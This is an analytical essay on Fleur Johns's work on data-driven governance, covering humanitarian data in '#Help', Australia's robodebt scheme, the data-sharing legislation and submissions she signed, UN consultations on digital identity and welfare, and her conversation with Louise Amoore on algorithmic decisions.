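Emergencies change because the data keeps refreshing. In her chapter on emergencies, subtitled "waiting and watching in the palliative present", Johns argues that the emphasis on data often leads to paralysis. Agencies put effort into better data when they could be improving conditions, and they focus more on the next update than on the years ahead. Wong suspects that the contrast with longer-term thinking arises because Johns includes development work, which was never about emergencies. HungerMap is a mixed case. Its original aims included triggering more surveys, which fits Johns's complaint about data that leads to more data, but WFP has since added forecasts.

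Johns bases her discussion of states on the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. In her view, digital data is changing how states meet each of these requirements. After a disaster, for example, aid agencies can use mobile phone records to follow people across a border, and may find that those people are getting help in places that outsiders regard as unsafe.

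Johns's strongest point, which she made to Ravn, is that others increasingly judge a state by how much data it holds. She compares this with the racist "standard of civilisation" that international lawyers once applied. A state with too little data on its own territory may look incompetent, and others may then call it "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat, a phrase some governments use to justify force on another state's soil. If Johns is right, a poor country has a reason to collect data on its people that has little to do with helping them.

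Wong disputes a different claim in this chapter, that data isolates states while older methods made them deal with one another. She calls it a stretch because data means something only when compared with other data. Her objection does not quite answer Johns, since datasets can be comparable without governments talking to each other. But Johns's own account of automated data-sharing between states, including the sharing of intelligence, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that data isolates them.

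*#Help* discusses contracts late, and Wong thinks Johns should have brought them forward. To use a company's data, an aid agency has to accept the company's terms on who may collect, keep and see it, and these agreements bring in the laws of several countries. This may be the most useful part of the book for a practising lawyer, because a contract has named parties and terms that somebody can renegotiate, although the people the data describes are not usually among those parties.

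### Effects on the people who receive aid

Johns told Ravn that the designers of these tools try hard to draw in the people the aid is for and encourage them to report regularly on their condition, but have no interest in kinds of feedback they did not ask for. A study of interfaces can support this claim quite well, since anyone can test it by opening a reporting app and looking at what it accepts.

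Whether those people then get less food, or the wrong kind of help, is a separate question. Wong criticises Johns for leaving out the consequences that data has for real people, and the criticism seems right, though Johns's method was never likely to supply them. She described it to Du as "a making, not a recording", and said that she does not use empirical work to prove or authenticate a claim. She was especially interested, she said, in the officials who try to make sense of the people they serve. In a *London Review of International Law* review quoted in the publicity for *#Help*, Stephen Humphreys praised the book as "on its face, a succinct descriptive account" with sharp analysis throughout. We can learn from a good description of a dashboard what an official was able to see, but somebody would still have to find out what the official did and who received food as a result.

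Other scholars have studied aid recipients directly. The media scholar Mirca Madianou began with a year of ethnography after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, and continued with more than a decade of fieldwork and desk research, according to York's (2026) review of her book *Technocolonialism*. Such work takes far longer than Johns's and depends on access that Johns chose to do without. It is better suited to showing harm, though Johns's approach makes it easier to compare many systems and identify their designers' assumptions.

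As with prototypes, Johns sees some room for recipients to act by using the tools in ways the designers did not intend. For instance, residents might use an app for reporting food shortages to report that the local aid office turns people away. But she also observes that designers work hard to screen out unintended uses, and they could filter out that complaint as an error.

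## Australian debate on government data and automated decisions

In Australia, public debate about governing by data mostly concerns how the government treats its own citizens, especially in welfare and tax. It covers two activities, and an agency can do either without the other. One is data sharing, in which an agency gives another agency access to its records. The other is automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems to make decisions, or parts of decisions, that people or institutions would otherwise make. Johns signed three submissions to the federal government on data sharing, but it was a group of her UNSW colleagues who wrote to the United Nations about robodebt, the country's best-known case of ADM.

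### Robodebt

Robodebt, a federal scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran in various forms from 2015 to 2020. Software compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the figures differed and the person did not produce payslips or similar records, the scheme could spread the yearly income evenly across the year and raise a debt on that basis.

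In an invented example with simplified rules, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13. While out of work she receives A$500 a fortnight, which the rules would cut by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 that fortnight. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her payment would have been A$50, so the scheme claims back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

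Officers had matched tax and welfare records before, but had used a mismatch as a reason to make enquiries. The unlawful step was to treat a yearly average as proof of overpayment, because social security law assessed income by the fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for one debt raised this way, and it later undertook to refund hundreds of thousands of others.

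A few months before that concession, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and colleagues (2019), in *Submission to the OHCHR Thematic Report to the United Nations General Assembly*, assessed robodebt against the rule-of-law principles of transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law. They concluded that the lessons for other automated systems are about design choices. Consistency seems the least useful test here, because software that averages everybody's income is consistent but still harms people with uneven earnings.

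In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected by a decision should have a clear path to seek review, that departments should explain in plain language how they use automated decision-making, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and in November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework.

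A narrower change, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, is already law. From 10 December 2026, organisations that the Act covers, including federal agencies, must disclose certain uses of ADM in their privacy policies. The duty applies to decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The woman in the example would learn from the disclosure that a computer had used her income data, but she would probably need the business rules to learn that it had averaged her income.

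### The law on sharing government data

The submissions that Johns signed belong to a separate reform. According to Wheelahan's *Streamlining the responsible sharing of public sector data*, that reform followed a 2017 report by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. In 2018 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for comments on a new law. Its issues paper covered the scope and purposes of sharing, risk management and the role of a data commissioner, according to the *Response to the Data Sharing and Release Legislation issues paper* by Australia's university librarians (CAUL).

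Johns and eight colleagues wrote the four-page *Response to issues paper on data sharing and release* (Bennett Moses, Buckley and colleagues, 2019), which UNSW dates to 2018. In a follow-up that Johns did not sign, *Submission to the Data Sharing and Release Legislative Reforms Discussion Paper*, Bennett Moses, Churches and colleagues (2019) recalled the response's point that the existing law was a needless patchwork that left officials confused and reluctant to share data even where they could. The group therefore started from the view that some sharing should be easier.

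The government published a draft Data Availability and Transparency Bill in September 2020. According to MinterEllison's *Release of the Data Availability and Transparency Bill*, it would allow but not require agencies to share data with accredited users. Agencies could share data to deliver government services, inform policy and programs, or support research and development. The bill did not itself automate any decision.

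Johns and four others responded to the bill in Allens Hub's *Data Availability and Transparency Bill 2020* (2020). After the bill reached Parliament, Johns and nine others signed Allens Hub's *Inquiry into the Data Availability and Transparency Bill 2020* (2021), a joint submission to a Senate committee with the Australian Society for Computers and Law and the UNSW Institute for Cyber Security. Neither document shows who wrote which part.

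Both groups praised the government's consultation and its plan to publish data sharing agreements. They wanted the bill to name accountability among its objects, because this would affect how courts and officials read the safeguards. They also objected that the bill made ethics processes one consideration among several. A university project that needs ethics approval cannot go ahead without it. A company, however, might count market research as "research" and use people's data without their consent to charge them different prices. The signatories cited a 2020 survey in which only 9% of Australians were "very comfortable" with the government using their personal information for research, policy or services.

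Other requests were that foreign bodies get access only if their country has comparable privacy law, and that agreements set a date for deleting the data. The 2021 group also asked Parliament to state that informed consent is the expected basis for using personal information for a new purpose. Under the bill, only participants in the scheme could complain about a breach through the scheme's own complaints process, and the group wanted the people described by the data to have that right too.

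The bill barred data sharing for law enforcement, but clause 15(4) allowed it for matters that related to enforcement only in a general way. Allens Hub gives the example of data showing that people in one suburb are more likely to cheat on their taxes. A policy of checking every return from that suburb could count as a program to protect public revenue, which the bill allowed, or as detecting tax evasion, which it did not. The example also bears on ADM, since a tax office could easily program its software to select returns by postcode.

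In 2020 the group wanted the clause deleted or, failing that, given a separate box on the standard agreement. In 2021 the larger group asked only for guidance and a public register of agreements that relied on the clause. The 2021 request was probably more realistic, but the register would record an agency's use of the clause, not who in the suburb had faced an audit.

The group's 2020 argument that the draft's bar on sharing left out offences punishable by prison looks weak. The draft barred sharing to investigate "an offence or a contravention of a law punishable by a pecuniary penalty", and "an offence" can be read on its own in that phrase to cover all offences. The 2021 submission does not repeat the argument.

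The bill dealt with data that agencies already controlled, but not with how they had obtained it, from whom and on what terms. In both documents, the signatories asked in nearly the same words for official guidelines to cover this, because a contract with a private supplier can limit what an agency may do with the data later. This request is the closest to Johns's own writing, as she makes a similar point about aid agencies in *#Help*.

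Parliament passed the Data Availability and Transparency Act in 2022, limiting accredited users to Australian governments and universities. The UNSW groups had suggested addressing concerns about companies and foreign bodies through conditions on access, but Parliament excluded both. Many other people had commented on the bill, so it would be wrong to credit the change to the UNSW submissions. The Act's objects mention integrity, transparency and confidence, but not accountability.

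### Two submissions to the United Nations

In 2019 Johns also contributed to two UN consultations with Caroline Compton, her colleague on the humanitarian data project. The first was a "virtual summit" on digital identity for refugees, which the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, held with the Canadian immigration department. In *Global Virtual Summit on Digital Identity for Refugees*, UNHCR asked what a "good" digital identity would look like. It hoped such an identity would give refugees more opportunities and let them contribute more to the places where they live. The summit received 90 submissions and ended with a workshop in Ottawa, according to UNHCR's *How digital identity can enable the Global Compact on Refugees* (2019).

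Johns and Compton wrote the submission with Bennett Moses and Zalnieriute from the Allens Hub and the refugee lawyers Jane McAdam and Guy Goodwin-Gill, all of UNSW. UNSW's *Risks and rewards in digital identity for refugees* (2019) describes the submission as a survey of likely complications and ways to reduce risk, covering privacy, security, new technologies and the place of digital identity in refugee policy. The group raised concerns about how people would resolve disputes and about how digital identity affects what the Allens Hub's *Hub Submission* calls "polity formation". This seems to mean that an identity system helps decide who belongs to a political community, as well as recording who they are.

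The concern about disputes is easier to turn into a rule. If a camp database gives a refugee the wrong birth date, she may lose her place at school or be treated as an adult, and she has no government of her own to complain to. A system could let her see the record and ask someone other than the officer who made it to review it.

In the second consultation, Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, asked how digital technology in "social protection", or welfare, affects human rights, especially for people in poverty. UNSW's publication list records a submission by Johns and Compton, separate from the one by Zalnieriute and colleagues on robodebt. Privacy International's *We read all the submissions sent to the UN Special Rapporteur* (2019) found that discrimination and exclusion were perhaps the most common concern in the 56 submissions then public. Eight were from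 or about Australia and New Zealand. Some submitters also objected that automated systems shift the burden of proof from the government to the individual, as robodebt did when it asked people for old payslips.

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". He argued that governments often present digital systems as neutral improvements while cutting welfare budgets, narrowing eligibility and imposing harsher penalties. He wanted governments to first ask how technology could raise poor people's standard of living, instead of concentrating on fraud and savings. He drew on some 60 submissions and two expert meetings, so the influence of any one submission is hard to trace.

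Alston also discusses digital identity, and his example from Kenya shows why the two consultations overlap. In 2019 Kenya required everyone in the country over the age of six, including refugees, to give biometric data for an identity card they would need for government services. The High Court ruled that registration could continue if it was voluntary, and that services could not depend on it. Alston cites reports that the government was threatening to withdraw benefits from people who had not registered.

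### The conversation with Louise Amoore

Johns discussed automated decisions more directly in *Cloud Ethics*, a UNSW Centre for Ideas public conversation with Louise Amoore, the geographer whose interviews with software designers Johns had used in 2014. They spoke about a year and a half after Amoore's book of the same name came out in 2020. Johns was the host and mostly asked questions, so she gave her own views in only a few remarks.

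She first asked Amoore to explain how machine-learning algorithms work and what they do, then turned to two familiar remedies that Amoore rejects. The first is to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person makes the final decision. Amoore replied that people's judgement changes as they work with a machine. Surgeons Amoore had interviewed used "we" to mean the team and its robot. A machine-learning system also contains the results of many earlier human decisions. For example, when British police use an algorithm to help decide whether to hold a suspect, the algorithm bases its estimate on what happened to thousands of other people.

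The second remedy is to remove bias. Amoore pointed out that a machine-learning model has to give some signals more weight than others to produce an output. She discussed an algorithm that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications. A legal challenge by the campaign group Foxglove led to the removal of nationality from the algorithm's inputs. Amoore called this kind of intervention necessary but insufficient, because the model could still learn to discriminate in other ways. Johns agreed that a legal win can make the matter seem "done and dusted", and compared the remaining work with the long histories of feminist and First Nations movements.

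Amoore's criticism of the human in the loop is less convincing for robodebt. The scheme used a fixed rule that did not learn, and an officer who phoned the woman's employer would have found the mistake. Amoore discussed a similar case, the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020 after the pandemic stopped exams. It was also an old-fashioned set of rules, and students demanded that the government scrap it. She admired them for defending an open future instead of asking for a fairer formula, but a correct formula would probably have satisfied the woman with the false debt.

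Towards the end, Amoore described a colleague's research on synthetic data, which algorithms generate so that developers can train other algorithms without real people's records. Johns replied that the whole vocabulary of data protection and privacy "really doesn't speak to this at all". The submissions she signed in 2020 and 2021, by contrast, rely heavily on privacy law, consent and complaints. The two positions are compatible, since the bill dealt with real records and a parliamentary committee wants amendments to the bill in front of it. But the submissions show how little of her theory has gone into the Australian law reform she took part in.

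### ADM+S and the evidence on Johns's role

The largest Australian research effort on these questions is ADM+S, which RMIT University hosts and the ARC funds from 2020 to 2027. Its stated purpose is to help develop "responsible, ethical and inclusive" ADM. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 230 members at eight universities, 20 partner organisations and ten submissions to major inquiries in the year. The partners include the Australian Red Cross, the Australian Council of Social Service and Google Australia.

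Four research programs at ADM+S study the data, machines, institutions and people that make up an automated system. Four focus areas apply this work to news and media, mobilities (transport and movement), health, and social services. ADM+S says it chose these fields because they already use such technology widely and have institutions that governments and communities built to reduce social risks. Robodebt is an example of what can go wrong when one of those institutions adopts a new system.

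Johns was not among the 20 people listed on ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* page in November 2025 or the 22 listed there in June 2026. She was also not on its *Associate Investigators* page in June 2026. Two chief investigators left the list and four joined between those dates, so these pages alone do not rule out an earlier role.

Her UNSW profile, which covers the earlier years, did not mention ADM+S as of September 2024. It listed her appointments, editorial boards and grants, including one of A$12,000 for a conference in Cairo, so she is unlikely to have left out a leading role in a national research centre. Her University of Sydney profile does not mention such a role either. Both universities belong to the centre, so she may still have attended its events or worked informally with its members.

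Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, is a chief investigator at the centre, where she works in the institutions program and sits on the executive committee. In September 2024 she gave a webinar for JMI (2024), a Sydney policy institute, on the "where", "what" and "how" of ADM in Australian governments. She had recently led a study for the New South Wales Ombudsman in which state agencies and local councils reported 275 automated systems that they used or planned to use.

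Weatherall's study covers what systems exist and what they do, which a government needs to know before it can audit them or tell people how to seek review. Johns usually starts with one or two systems and examines how they change what officials notice and whom they treat as a group. An inventory like Weatherall's could have recorded that robodebt existed and averaged incomes, but Johns's approach is better suited to examining why officials came to accept a yearly average as a description of someone's life.
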